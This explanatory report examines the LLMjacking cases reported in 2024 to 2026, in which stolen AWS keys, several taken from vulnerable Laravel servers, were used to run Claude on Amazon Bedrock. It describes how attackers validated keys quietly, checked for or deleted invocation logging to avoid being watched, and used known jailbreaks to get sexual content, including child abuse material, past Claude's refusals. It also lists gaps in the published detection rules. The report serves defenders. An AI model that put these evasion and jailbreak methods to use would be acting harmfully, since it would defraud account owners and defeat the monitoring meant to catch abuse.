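# Sysdig's May 2024 LLMjacking report: stolen AWS credentials and the abuse of Claude on Amazon Bedrock

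## Hosted models, cloud keys and the Laravel flaw

LLMjacking is the use of someone else's paid access to a large language model without permission, usually through stolen credentials. The name comes from the security company Sysdig. In *LLMjacking*, Sysdig researcher Alessandro Brucato (2024) described how intruders broke into a web server, stole credentials for an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and tried them on Anthropic's Claude models. Thieves had been taking cloud credentials from such servers for years, mostly to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. Using them to access language models was new in 2024, or at least newly noticed.

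### Calling a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and the provider bills the customer by use. AWS customers call hosted models, including Claude, through Amazon Bedrock; Microsoft and Google sell similar services. A customer can use a program or a single typed command to send Bedrock the model's name, the prompt and a limit on the length of the answer. Bedrock returns the answer either all at once or piece by piece as the model produces it.

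In the spring of 2024, customers had to ask AWS to enable a model before they could use it. AWS approved some models automatically, but for Claude it required a form describing the intended use, according to its instructions on the help site AWS re:Post. Brucato considered this "more of a speed bump" than an obstacle to a thief, since approval usually came quickly. AWS has since removed most of this process. Under a change announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), models have worked by default in all commercial regions since 15 October 2025, and only Anthropic's still require a one-time form. AWS's *Request access to models* states that access is granted as soon as the customer submits the form, and that customers who reach Claude through a newer network address, the bedrock-mantle endpoint, don't need one.

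### Tokens and quotas

Bedrock charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, with separate prices for input (the prompt) and output (the answer). For Claude 2, the older of the two Claude generations in the Sysdig case, Brucato gave prices of $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. A 1,000-token prompt with a 300-token answer therefore cost about a cent and a half. Running up a large bill takes a great many requests, and the quota limits their number.

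AWS sets a quota in tokens per minute for each model in each region (a geographical area containing a group of its data centers). Input and output tokens both count toward the quota, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. An account that can call the same model in several regions has a separate quota in each. Brucato put the limit for Claude 2 at 500,000 tokens a minute. A reply from about the same time in AWS re:Post's *ThrottlingException occurs randomly for Claude-2.1 Runtime* gives 200,000 tokens and 100 requests a minute, citing AWS's quota page. AWS may have set different limits for different regions or versions, but neither source discusses this. The difference matters because worst-case cost estimates are proportional to the quota.

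A quota also caps the rate of spending rather than the total, so a thief who stays just under it can keep running up charges for as long as the key works. The owner draws on the same quota, so, as Brucato pointed out, an intruder who uses all of it can shut the owner's own programs out of the model.

AWS now also lists a daily token cap for each account and region. Output tokens also count more heavily against the quota than they used to. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives a rate of five quota tokens per output token for Claude models up to version 4.7, and ten or fifteen for later ones. Customers still pay only for the tokens they use. A request to Claude Sonnet 4 with 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens takes 1,500 tokens from the quota, but the customer pays for 1,100. At the five-to-one rate, a quota of 500,000 tokens a minute allows at most 100,000 output tokens.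 Multiplying the quota by the price gave a fair estimate of the maximum bill for Claude 2, but would overstate it for a newer model.

### Why a key is enough

A program proves which AWS account it acts for with an access key, which AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* defines as a key ID and a secret. The program signs each request with the secret, and AWS checks the signature and charges the account behind the key. Nothing in the signature shows whether the program belongs to the customer or to someone else. AWS's *Secure access keys* states that anyone who holds the keys has the same access as their owner.

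A long-term key also stays valid until someone revokes it. AWS therefore advises customers to use short-lived temporary credentials and to give each key only the permissions its program needs. Customers can also restrict a key to their own network addresses. Any of these measures would have made a stolen key less useful, but customers have to set them up themselves. A thief can't use a key to run Claude on Bedrock if the key lacks permission to call Bedrock. But if a company saves trouble by giving broad permissions to a key meant for storing files or sending email, anyone who steals it can also use every model the account can reach.

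Bedrock has since added its own API keys, a simpler kind of credential that can also be long-lived. A program sends the whole key with every request, whereas the older method never transmits the secret. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* treats this as a surprising choice for AWS.

### What the account records

CloudTrail, AWS's record of the calls made on an account, is one of two kinds of record that can show a customer what happened. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the entry for a call to a model includes the user and access key, the time, the region, the model, the caller's network address and a label for the software that made the call. AWS turns CloudTrail on when the customer opens the account, and recent entries appear automatically in the account's event history, but a customer who wants a lasting archive has to create one.

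CloudTrail does not record prompts or answers. Bedrock's optional invocation logging stores the full text of both, along with token counts. It is off by default, and the customer has to turn it on and choose where to store the logs within the same region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

| | CloudTrail | Invocation logging |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | On | Off |
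| User, time and model | Yes | Yes |
| Caller's network address | Yes | No |
| Prompts and answers | No | Yes |
| Token counts | Now, for streamed answers | Yes |
| Calls through bedrock-mantle | Only if the customer turns this on | No |

A victim with the default settings can therefore learn that somebody called Claude several thousand times from an unfamiliar address, but nothing about what the caller wanted. Investigators have to infer the motive from other evidence, such as the thief's tools or records from an account where someone had already switched the logging on.

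The last row of the table describes a recent complication. On the older endpoint, CloudTrail records ordinary model calls at no extra charge. On the newer one, bedrock-mantle, AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes them as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns them on and pays for them. A company that watches only the older endpoint will miss a thief who uses bedrock-mantle.

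### CVE-2021-3129

The server in the Sysdig case ran Laravel, an open-source framework for building websites in PHP. Brucato traced the break-in to CVE-2021-3129, a flaw in Ignition, the component that builds Laravel's error pages. In debug mode, an error produces a detailed page that helps developers find the fault. This mode is meant for development, but some owners leave it on when they put a site on the public internet.

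Ignition made insecure use of two standard PHP functions, one that reads files and one that writes them, according to *CVE-2021-3129 Detail* in the national vulnerability database kept by NIST, the US standards institute. On a site in debug mode, this let a stranger run their own code on the server. The flaw affects Ignition before 2.5.2 and, for sites in debug mode, Laravel before 8.4.2. NIST scores it 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", because an attacker can reach it over the network with little difficulty, without an account on the site or any action from the people who work there.

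The database entry dates from 12 January 2021. On 18 September 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, with a deadline of 9 October for mitigation. The catalog entry notes that the flaw has been used in ransomware campaigns. The listing date does not show when the attacks began. By the spring of 2024, owners of servers still open to the flaw had had more than three years to update them or turn debug mode off.

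### The settings file

Even a small company's website with little else worth stealing may hold credentials that a thief can sell. A Laravel application commonly keeps its settings in a file named .env. Because the application has to send email, store files and reach its database, the file often holds the passwords and keys for those services, including AWS access keys. An intruder who can run code on the server can generally read whatever the application can read, including the .env file.

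Often the thief does not need to run code on the server to steal credentials. FBI and CISA's *Known Indicators of Compromise Associated with Androxgh0st Malware* (2024), issued on 16 January, describes a program that steals them from .env files in bulk. Androxgh0st uses a network of hijacked machines to search the internet for Laravel sites. It checks whether each site's .env file is publicly accessible, as it is on a badly configured server, then searches the file for logins to email services and AWS. A second method of requesting the file appears to be aimed at sites in debug mode.

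Androxgh0st's operators have other ways in, including an older Laravel flaw, CVE-2018-15133, which can let an attacker who has obtained the application's secret key run code on the site. According to WA SOC's *Laravel added to CISA Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalog* (2024), it affects Laravel up to version 5.5.40 and versions 5.6.0 to 5.6.29. The Sysdig case involved a different flaw, and the advisory is no reason to think that Androxgh0st's operators took part in that intrusion. But it shows that by the start of 2024 the theft of AWS keys from Laravel servers was common and automated enough for the FBI to warn the public.

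SentinelLABS's *Dissecting AlienFox* covers another set of scripts, in versions dating from February 2022 onward, that pull AWS keys out of Laravel .env files and save them to a text file with details of the server. People traded the set on Telegram, and parts of it were free on GitHub. Other researchers had filed some of the same scripts under Androxgh0st, so the two names should not be counted as separate waves of theft.

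### What stolen keys were for

According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, thieves with a working AWS key almost always tried three services first in the years before 2024: the email service, to send spam; the server rental service, to mine cryptocurrency; and the service that manages users and permissions, to widen or keep their access.

Much of attackers' interest in Laravel comes from wanting to send spam. Later versions of AlienFox could check a stolen account's email sending limit and then send spam through it. The security company Lacework reported in December 2022 that nearly a third of the compromised-key incidents it had seen involved spam or malicious email, and it linked most of that activity to Androxgh0st, according to ITPro's *This malware is trying to steal your AWS keys and more*.

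Cryptocurrency miners run calculations to earn digital coins, and they profit most when someone else pays for the computers. Google found that 86 percent of 50 recently compromised servers on its cloud were used for mining, according to The Block's *Hacked cloud accounts are being used to mine crypto, says Google* (2021). The sample is small, comes from a different provider, and includes servers hijacked by any method. *CloudKeys in the Air*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case closer to Sysdig's. Unit 42 deliberately published AWS keys on GitHub, and one group found and used them within five minutes. The group then started large rented servers in one region after another to mine a currency called Monero. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, the researchers counted 474 separate miners working for the group, each probably a hijacked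 AWS server.

Unit 42 had to disable a safeguard to see this much. GitHub scans public code for AWS keys and notifies AWS, which had restricted the exposed keys within two minutes. The keys' appearance on GitHub triggered the restriction, not anything the thieves did with them. The scan doesn't cover a key that a thief copies from a .env file on a private server, and the key's owner may learn of the theft only from CloudTrail or the bill.

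## The intrusion Sysdig reported in May 2024

The intruders broke into a server running a version of Laravel vulnerable to CVE-2021-3129, took cloud credentials from it, used them to enter an AWS account and tried to call Claude 2 and Claude 3 on Bedrock. Brucato documents the attempted Bedrock calls much more fully than the earlier steps. The report includes a Bedrock log entry but nothing from the web server, and it does not identify the file that held the credentials, which on a Laravel server was most likely .env.

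The printed entry records one of the intruders' calls to Claude 2. The caller used the credentials of an IAM user, the type of AWS identity that long-term keys belong to, and Amazon's standard Python library on a Windows computer. Brucato removed the date and account number from the entry. The intruders made such calls only in regions that offered Bedrock, of which there were seven at the time.

### The ten-service script

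The calls came from a script that checked whether credentials worked and what they gave access to. It covered ten services: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure, ElevenLabs, Google's MakerSuite, Mistral, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Vertex AI. Brucato calls all ten language model services, which is slightly imprecise. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI sell access to their own models, while Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI are cloud platforms that host models from several developers. MakerSuite gave programmers access to Google's models. ElevenLabs makes synthetic speech, and OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies' models.

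Brucato documents abuse only on Bedrock. An AWS access key doesn't work at OpenAI or ElevenLabs, so the intruders would have needed other credentials for the other nine services, and Brucato mentions none on the Laravel server. The script would be most useful to someone with a large number of stolen keys of different kinds, many of which no longer work.

The intruders may not have chosen the ten services themselves. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking* reproduces a case study of the intrusion from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case study describes the script as a bulk key checker that the intruders "obtained" and that can also look up an account's balance and available models. If they took the tool ready-made, the list reflects what its programmer thought worth checking and is weak evidence of what these intruders were after.

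### A request for -1 tokens

To check whether a stolen key worked, the script sent Bedrock a request that set the limit on the length of Claude's answer to -1 tokens, which was quieter than asking Claude a question. Bedrock rejected the request with a validation error and a message giving the permitted range, 1 to 1,000,000.

This showed the intruders that the key had permission to call Claude 2 and that the model was enabled on the account. Otherwise, according to Brucato, Bedrock would have returned an access-denied error. Claude generated no text in either case, so there was no output to charge for and nothing on the bill to alert the account's owner.

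A validation error does not prove access by itself. A request from an account under a security restriction can also produce one, with the message "Operation not allowed", according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?*. AWS's *How do I resolve validation exceptions in Amazon Bedrock?* gives a similar example for a user without permission to call the model. The message in the Sysdig case is stronger evidence of access because it concerns the length of the answer, so Bedrock had evidently got as far as checking the request's settings.

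### The query about logging

The intruders also used the GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration command to request the account's Bedrock logging settings. The reply shows whether the account stores prompts and answers, and where. A thief can learn from this whether the owner will be able to read them and, if so, drop the key and try another.

Logging was apparently on for this account. Brucato writes that "in our setup" the team sent invocation logs to both of the storage services Bedrock supports, to collect as much data as possible, and the sample reply in the report shows both enabled. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) stated that the attackers it had observed earlier avoided keys with logging enabled. That is plausible, but the May report documents only the query, not what the intruders did after they saw the reply. Ian Ahl of the security company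 Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024) that at least some other thieves ignore accounts where logging is on.

The report includes one invocation log with a readable prompt, a request for a story about a young wizard. Brucato uses it to illustrate the log format and does not attribute it to the intruders. The report never shows Claude answering a prompt from them.

### OAI Reverse Proxy

Sysdig based its theory of the motive mainly on a reference in the script's code to another program, OAI Reverse Proxy. This open-source software passes users' requests on to language model services while keeping the credentials for those services hidden from the users.

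*OAI Reverse Proxy* has ordinary lawful uses. An early description suggests using it to give a friend access to a model "via keys you own" without handing over the keys. App developers can also use it to keep their keys out of apps that run on customers' devices, where anyone could extract them. The proxy forwards requests for text and refuses those that would change the account, so a guest can't raise the spending limit or create new keys.

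Later versions of the proxy could serve many users. *OAI Reverse Proxy*, by khanon, lists features that include key rotation, rate-limit handling, temporary user accounts and a token quota for each user. The operator loads a pool of keys, and users log in with credentials that work only on the proxy. When one key reaches its limit, the proxy can send requests through another. Users never see the keys, so they can't copy them or bypass the operator. These features are as useful to someone with stolen accounts as they are to a company with several accounts of its own.

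According to Brucato, the documentation says the software will not use an AWS key that has invocation logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy". This rule is harder to explain by ordinary use, because an operator who owns the account can decide whether to keep logs, and khanon's feature list includes optional logging of prompts and answers by the proxy itself. The rule makes more sense if the proxy's operator doesn't own the AWS account, though it could also protect users who don't want a third party to keep their conversations.

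Brucato ties the proxy to this intrusion with two pieces of evidence. The script refers to it, and some attempts to use models on the compromised account carried a user-agent, the label with which software identifies itself, that matched OAI Reverse Proxy. The evidence is stronger in combination, because a reference in code shows only that the programmer knew of the proxy, and a caller can put any text in a user-agent. But readers cannot check the match from the report, because the log entry it prints carries the label of Amazon's Python library instead.

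If the proxy refuses keys with logging on, and logging was on, it should have rejected this key. The matching calls may have been the proxy's own checks, since it has to query the logging setting to follow its rule. The intruders may also have altered the software, which is open source. Brucato does not discuss the discrepancy.

The report illustrates the proxy with pictures of servers found running on the public internet that had counters for tokens and costs. Brucato states that there is no evidence connecting these servers to the attack.

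### What Sysdig inferred

Early in the report, Brucato writes that the attackers "intend to sell LLM access to other cybercriminals". Later passages are more cautious, describing the proxy as "suggesting a financial motivation" and saying that a proxy could help the attackers make money if they wanted to sell access. The cautious versions fit the evidence better, because Brucato reports no advertisement, price, customer or payment. A proxy that shares stolen keys among friends would leave the same traces as one that sells access to strangers. Sysdig's September report gives motives ranging from free personal use to resale, and describes OAI Reverse Proxy as the most popular proxy among users of SillyTavern, a chat program for role-play.

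Resale is still only a guess in this case, but it is a reasonable one, because somebody who checks keys in bulk and runs software for managing many users probably has more capacity than one person needs. Brucato also suggests, without evidence, that the intruders may have wanted to extract the models' training data. An attempt to do that would show up in the prompts, but the report includes none of the intruders' prompts.

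Brucato does not name the victim or say when the intrusion happened, though Sysdig's *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) puts the discovery in April 2024. The report also doesn't give an actual bill. Its figure of over $46,000 a day is a worst case calculated from prices and quotas.

It is unclear whether the intrusion had a victim in the usual sense. The words "in our setup" suggest that Sysdig ran the account as a honeypot, a system deliberately exposed so researchers can watch intruders. This would explain why the optional logs were on and why the researchers could see so much. But Brucato never calls the system a honeypot, and the phrase could also refer to a separate test account that the team used to study the commands. The calls to Bedrock would be real either way. If the account was a honeypot, though, the case does not show that a business lost control of its AWS account, and the owner's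 loss was only ever hypothetical.

### How the story grew

Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials* repeated the most definite version of the motive, reporting that the attack "aimed to sell LLM access", which closely follows Brucato's opening. Crystal Morin, a Sysdig strategist quoted in the article, was less definite. Morin suggested that attackers might want to extract sensitive data, write malicious code or find vulnerabilities, and called the options "endless".

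In October, Krebs on Security wrote that the researchers "found the attackers sold LLM access to other cybercriminals", but Brucato had found no sale. Krebs also dated the report to June rather than May. According to the version of the MITRE ATLAS case study on PromptRiskDB, the intruders used OAI Reverse Proxy to set up a service in front of the stolen models. The matching user-agent is some evidence that they ran the software, but Brucato did not find a working service connected with them. The case study is more careful than Krebs about resale, stating only that such a service "could be used" for it.

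The AI Incident Database's *Incident 898* merges the May report with Sysdig's September one. Its description starts with the Laravel break-in, then covers costs of up to $100,000 a day, sanctions evasion and the enabling of new models, all of which come from the later report and other attacks. A reader could easily mistake this for the history of a single group, although the editor lists the two reports separately in the notes, acknowledges that combining them was difficult, and uses "allegedly" throughout. The entry also names all ten services in the script as implicated systems, including ElevenLabs, but the May report documents calls only to Bedrock.

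Sysdig's later accounts disagree about whether the access was stolen for resale. *What is LLMjacking?* states that the attacker "might be selling" access. Crystal Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking: From Emerging Threat to Black Market Reality*, describes commercial resale as a "once theoretical" prediction from early 2024 that other research has since confirmed. But Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, writes that LLMjacking "began as theft of paid model access for resale". Morin's version is the closest to the evidence from May 2024. Later proof that other thieves sell access makes resale more likely in the May 2024 case, but it doesn't establish that those intruders sold access.

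### The detection rule

Brucato's report includes a rule for Falco, an open-source security monitoring tool, and for Sysdig's commercial product. The rule raises a warning whenever CloudTrail records a validation error on InvokeModel, the basic command for calling a model on Bedrock. The warning lists the user, network address, region, model and user-agent.

The rule catches the -1 test on the first attempt, before the thief has run up any charges. It would also catch other deliberately faulty requests sent with the same command. Brucato (2024), in *Bedrock Slip*, reports that several attackers have tested keys this way, so the rule is useful beyond this one case.

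Many honest mistakes would also trigger this warning. AWS's help pages list a mistyped model name, a badly formatted request and a prompt that is too long, among others. Claude 3 also rejects the request format that Claude 2 accepted, so a developer moving a program from Claude 2 to Claude 3 could trigger a run of warnings. A single warning is worth checking in an account where nobody is supposed to use Bedrock, but staff may soon learn to ignore the warnings in an account where a team is building on Bedrock.

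The security company Elastic later published a rule, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* (2024), that triggers only when one user causes more than three validation errors within a minute. Elastic still lists honest misunderstanding as a cause of false alarms. A thief who tests one model in three regions stays below this higher threshold. Elastic's rule also depends on invocation logging, whereas Sysdig's uses CloudTrail.

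Sysdig's rule misses a good deal:

- A test that ends in an access-denied error. The owner gets no warning that somebody has stolen the key, even though it may open other parts of the account.
- A valid request. A thief who asks for a one-word answer pays almost nothing with the owner's money and causes no error.
- The query about logging, which CloudTrail records under another name. Most programs that only need answers from a model have little reason to make this query, so it could support a useful warning of its own.
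- Tests that use other commands. AWS lists four main commands for calling models on the older Bedrock endpoint, and the rule watches one. Sysdig saw attackers adopt another, Converse, within 30 days of its announcement.
- Calls through bedrock-mantle, even where the customer pays to record them, because CloudTrail files them under a different source, as AWS points out.

For about a month in the summer of 2024, the rule could not catch even the -1 test. Brucato's team found that after 8 July CloudTrail stopped recording the error code for these failed calls, so they looked like successful ones. The team reported the problem on 17 July, and AWS announced a fix on 9 August. In the meantime, anyone relying on the rule would have seen no warnings and might have found that reassuring.

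A newer rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), raises an alert when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then successfully calls one within 15 minutes. It covers all four commands and doesn't require an error. But it would have missed the calls in Brucato's report, which doesn't describe anyone listing models or making a successful request. Using both rules therefore works better than using either alone.

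### Three ways to prevent it

Brucato recommends three measures, each of which would stop the attack at a different stage. The first is to find and fix known vulnerabilities, which would have kept the intruders off the Laravel server.

The second is to manage secrets so that credentials do not sit in plain text where an intruder can read them. This helps most against thieves who copy .env files in bulk. It protects less reliably against someone who can run code on the server, because the application still has to obtain its credentials and the intruder may be able to obtain them the same way.

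The third is to give each account only the permissions it needs, using tools that look for excessive ones. Brucato also points to service control policies, which let a company set limits across all its AWS accounts. A company that doesn't use Bedrock can use these policies to block it everywhere, including for keys whose individual permissions are too broad.

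## What two later investigations recorded in 2024

The May report contained no prompts from the intruders, but two investigations later in 2024 recorded tens of thousands. Sysdig kept collecting prompts and answers through Bedrock's invocation logging and published its findings on 18 September. Permiso leaked one of its own keys in June to see who would use it, and reported the results on 3 October. Most of the use both companies recorded was role-play with invented characters, much of it sexual.

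### 85,000 requests to Bedrock

Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests. Intruders usually sent a few hundred a day, but on 11 July they sent 61,000 in three hours, or between five and six a second. They sent another 15,000 on 24 July. These two bursts make up about nine-tenths of the total.

Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July and a doubling of the network addresses involved over the first half of 2024, and took both as signs that LLMjacking was spreading. Both are weaker evidence of this than they seem. A single busy operator could have produced the July rise. Sysdig's count of addresses over time covered a single set of credentials, so it may reflect one stolen key passing between users rather than more thefts.

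About 99 percent of the calls were requests for a model to generate an answer, whereas the documented calls in the May case only tested whether the key worked. About 95 percent of the prompts were role-play, in which the user chats with a model that plays a character. These chats were mostly sexual.

Sysdig then filtered the data down to about 4,800 prompts, which it reports were 80 percent English and 10 percent Korean, with some Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. It doesn't explain the filter, but 4,800 is a little over 5 percent of 85,000, so these may be the prompts left after the researchers removed the role-play. If so, the language figures cover only the other requests and don't indicate where the role-players came from.

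In the remaining examples, one user wanted help with the last round of a picture puzzle, and others had Claude extract text from images, mainly for adult content. Another asked a model for a script that would query Claude 3 Opus continuously, save the answers and start again whenever Claude refused. The script's output file names suggest that this user was collecting generated conversations in bulk, perhaps to train another model, though Sysdig doesn't discuss the script's purpose. The script sent its requests through a proxy, which supports Brucato's view that such software gave users access to stolen accounts. None of the published prompts looks like an attempt to extract Claude's training data, the other motive Brucato had suggested.

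One user pasted parts of a university project, written in Russian, about a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. Sysdig used names in the text to place this person at a university in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig presents the case as an example of someone getting around sanctions and believes the prompts went through a bot hosted outside the country. It calls the student "the attacker", but someone using another person's bot may not have known that it ran on a stolen account.

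### Methods that changed after May

The intruders in the May case tried to use models that the account's owner had already enabled. By September, Sysdig had seen others enable models themselves. They listed the models, checked which were available and then used PutFoundationModelEntitlement, the command that switched a model on. In Sysdig's example, this enabled a model from AI21 Labs. Claude also required a form describing the intended use, and Sysdig saw intruders try to submit it but get errors. Permiso saw intruders complete the form or reuse one the owner had already submitted. The intruder in Permiso's honeypot often gave the same Brazilian web address for the company's website.

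According to AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS retired PutFoundationModelEntitlement and the web page where customers requested access when it began enabling most models by default in October 2025. Alerts for this command made sense in 2024 but are no longer useful.

Under AWS's current rules, the first call to a third-party model starts the subscription automatically. For models sold through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, the caller needs permission to subscribe, but only the first time anyone in the account uses the model. A company can submit Anthropic's one-time form from its main account to cover all the accounts under it, so the form may already have been submitted when a thief gets a key to one of those accounts.

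This also means that a customer has to deny calls to a model to keep it switched off. AWS warns that denying permission to subscribe does not block the first call. Deleting the agreement for a model doesn't help for long either, because the next call creates a new one.

Permiso's detection advice is also dated. Permiso recommended alerts for when long-term keys are used to check a model's availability or submit the form, because at the time only AWS's web console was supposed to use those commands. AWS now documents them for use in customers' own programs, so an honest developer could also trigger an alert.

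The May intruders checked whether logging was on, but some that Sysdig saw later deleted the logging settings, which stopped Bedrock from storing prompts and answers. CloudTrail keeps running when this happens, so the account owner can still see the calls and the deletion. Few programs that use a model have any reason to delete its logging settings, so even one deletion is worth investigating.

The third change was the use of Converse, a command that accepts the same message format for every model that supports it. InvokeModel requires a format specific to each model, so Converse is more convenient for testing keys against models from several developers. The May detection rule misses Converse calls. However, AWS states that denying permission to use InvokeModel also blocks Converse, so customers who blocked the older command are protected against both.

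Key-testing tools still use both Converse and InvokeModel. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, describes tools that test Bedrock access with Converse, and two other platforms that listed the available models and then tried InvokeModel on several Anthropic models. McCloskey, who works at the monitoring company Datadog, advises defenders to watch for both commands.

### A key left on GitHub

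Permiso had investigated several cases of Bedrock abuse at client companies, almost all of which began with an access key exposed on GitHub. None of the affected clients had turned on invocation logging, so Permiso could not tell what the intruders wanted. In June 2024 it set up a honeypot account with logging enabled, and on 25 June it put the account's key and secret in a file on GitHub.

People tried the key on Bedrock within minutes. Over the next six weeks, intruders from twelve networks used nine Bedrock commands, including the query about logging and several for gaining access to models.

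Thieves can now test stolen keys even faster. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a honeypot with AWS keys planted in fake .env files. Over six days in August and September 2026, one operator stole 53 sets of credentials and tried each on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of stealing it.

Permiso's timeline shows the first attempts to use its key within minutes of the leak, but heavy use began almost six weeks later, on 5 August, when one intruder's calls rose sharply. Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful calls in two days, nearly all from a single network address in Moldova. Krebs on Security wrote that a sex-chat service was using the key within minutes of the leak, which matches the timing of the first attempts but not of the surge.

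Almost all the conversations were sexual, and a small percentage involved the sexual abuse of children. Claude is meant to refuse such requests, but the prompts used known jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic told Permiso that it knew of these techniques and was working on fixes.

Permiso concluded that the intruder was running a role-play service for other people. This is a reasonable reading, since a server relaying many users' chats would produce a large number of varied conversations from one address. Permiso did not identify the service. Almost every character name it searched for also appeared on Chub, a website where users create and share characters, but Permiso called this link circumstantial. Chub told Krebs that its models ran on its own infrastructure and that it took no part in such attacks. It added that people can connect stolen keys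 to many other chat programs.

This is better evidence than anything in the May report that the operator was providing a service to others, but it doesn't settle whether the access was resold. Ian Ahl of Permiso described a business in which subscribers pay the operator while the owner of the stolen account pays for the model. The logs could record what users typed but not whether they had paid, so Ahl's account, though it may well be right, is an inference.

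### AWS's response

AWS noticed the exposed key on the day Permiso published it, opened a support case and suggested fixes. Permiso deliberately left the key active. On 1 August AWS flagged it again and applied its quarantine policy, a standard set of restrictions for leaked keys. In its 2023 experiment, Unit 42 had seen AWS restrict keys within two minutes, but Permiso's timeline includes no quarantine before August and no explanation for the delay.

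The quarantine did not cover Bedrock, and the surge began four days after AWS applied it. AWS cut off the abuse on 6 August, about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first misuse of the key.

AWS told Krebs that the researchers had "ignored fundamental security best practices" by publishing a key and then chose not to act on its warnings. Both points are fair, and an owner who revoked the key on the first day would have avoided the surge. But Permiso was copying a mistake its clients had made. A quarantine is most useful before the owner has acted, and this one gave no protection for Bedrock.

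AWS changed its quarantine policy on 2 October, the day before Permiso published its report, and confirmed to Krebs that the inclusion of Bedrock was new. The policy now blocked InvokeModel and its streaming version, batch jobs and two commands for gaining access to models. It didn't name Converse, but Converse depends on the permission for InvokeModel.

The new restrictions help only if AWS knows that a key has leaked, and scanning GitHub would not have caught the theft in the May case.

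### Who is missing from the logs

Neither set of prompts is a representative sample of LLMjacking, because both companies learned most about intruders who were careless or didn't mind being watched. Sysdig acknowledges that some intruders check whether logging is on, and that it could track only those who didn't. Permiso reports that OAI Reverse Proxy avoids logged accounts by default, and Ahl thought logging deterred at least some thieves.

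It is hard to know how the missing intruders differ. They might be running the same kind of role-play service with better software, or have more serious crimes to hide. Someone in Permiso's honeypot queried the logging settings, but Permiso doesn't report whether that person then left.

Permiso's description of the proxy may also help explain why, in the May case, calls matching OAI Reverse Proxy appeared on an account that apparently had logging on. If the proxy avoids such accounts only by default, an operator may be able to turn the check off without rewriting the software.

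Even if nobody avoided the logs, the percentages would need careful interpretation because they count prompts rather than people. A role-play chat can run to hundreds of messages, each a separate request, while someone who wants help with malicious code might send only a few. Role-play could therefore make up 95 percent of the prompts but a much smaller share of the users. A few operators also account for much of the data. Nearly all of Permiso's 75,000 calls came through one address, and most of Sysdig's requests arrived in three hours. The two investigations show that role-play was a major use of stolen access in the summer of 2024, but not how common it was among thieves overall.

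### Earlier thefts

Permiso saw the same kind of abuse on 20 February 2024, eleven weeks before Sysdig's report, when someone used a client's exposed key on Bedrock. Permiso did not publish the date until October, after Brucato had presented the May case as a "new attack".

People were stealing paid access to language models at least a year earlier. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys*, from June 2023, described a person who collected OpenAI keys from Replit, a website for writing and sharing code, where some programmers had left their keys in public projects. In March 2023 this person claimed to have found more than 1,000 working keys after checking about half of the search results.

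One of the stolen accounts had a usage limit of $150,000, and a screenshot showed about $1,039 spent that month. The thief offered access to it through a website and a Discord group with more than 500 members. OpenAI told Vice that it scanned large public code collections and revoked any keys it found.

This was the practice that Sysdig named LLMjacking in May 2024. The thief was giving the access away, so a system that shares stolen accounts with hundreds of people does not prove that someone is running a business. Besides the name, Sysdig's report added a documented case involving a hacked server, a cloud account and a tool that tested keys for ten services.

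### A leaked administrator key in 2026

The security company Fortinet investigated a more recent case on AWS. Ahmed (2026) covered it on 4 September in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*. Red Sky Alliance, a threat intelligence group, republished Fortinet's findings under the title *LLMjacking*.

The intruder used a leaked long-term access key with full administrator permissions to create a new user in the victim's account. They subscribed to one or more models through AWS Marketplace and began calling them at the victim's expense. The theft was harder to undo because revoking the leaked key alone would not remove the new user.

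Fortinet adds that in attacks of this kind, the intruder typically also creates a separate Bedrock API key for the new user, but it doesn't say that this happened here. The republished account doesn't give the victim's bill, name the models or include any prompts, so the case shows how an intruder can set up access but not what they wanted it for. The daily costs in the account come from earlier research.

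The key's permissions made much of the damage possible. An attacker with a key limited to calling one model could still have run up charges, but could not have created users or subscribed to other models. Fortinet recommends temporary credentials instead of long-term keys, with both CloudTrail and invocation logging turned on.

Fortinet also advises against treating every first use of Bedrock as an attack, because companies often adopt new AI services and a call made with a stolen key looks much like an ordinary one. It suggests looking for a second sign, such as a newly created user, an unfamiliar network address or a run of access-denied errors. In Fortinet's own case, the owner could have found the new user in the account's records before the first calls to a model.

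## What victims paid and what stolen access sold for

Brucato's estimate of over $46,000 a day rests on the price of Claude 2, its quota and a number of regions:

- An account can process at most 500,000 tokens a minute in one region.
- The average of the input and output prices is $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, so 500,000 tokens cost $8.
- At $8 a minute, a full day costs $11,520.
- Four regions cost $46,080.

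To reach Brucato's worst case, a thief would have to use the whole quota in four regions at once, every minute of the day.

### Testing the assumptions

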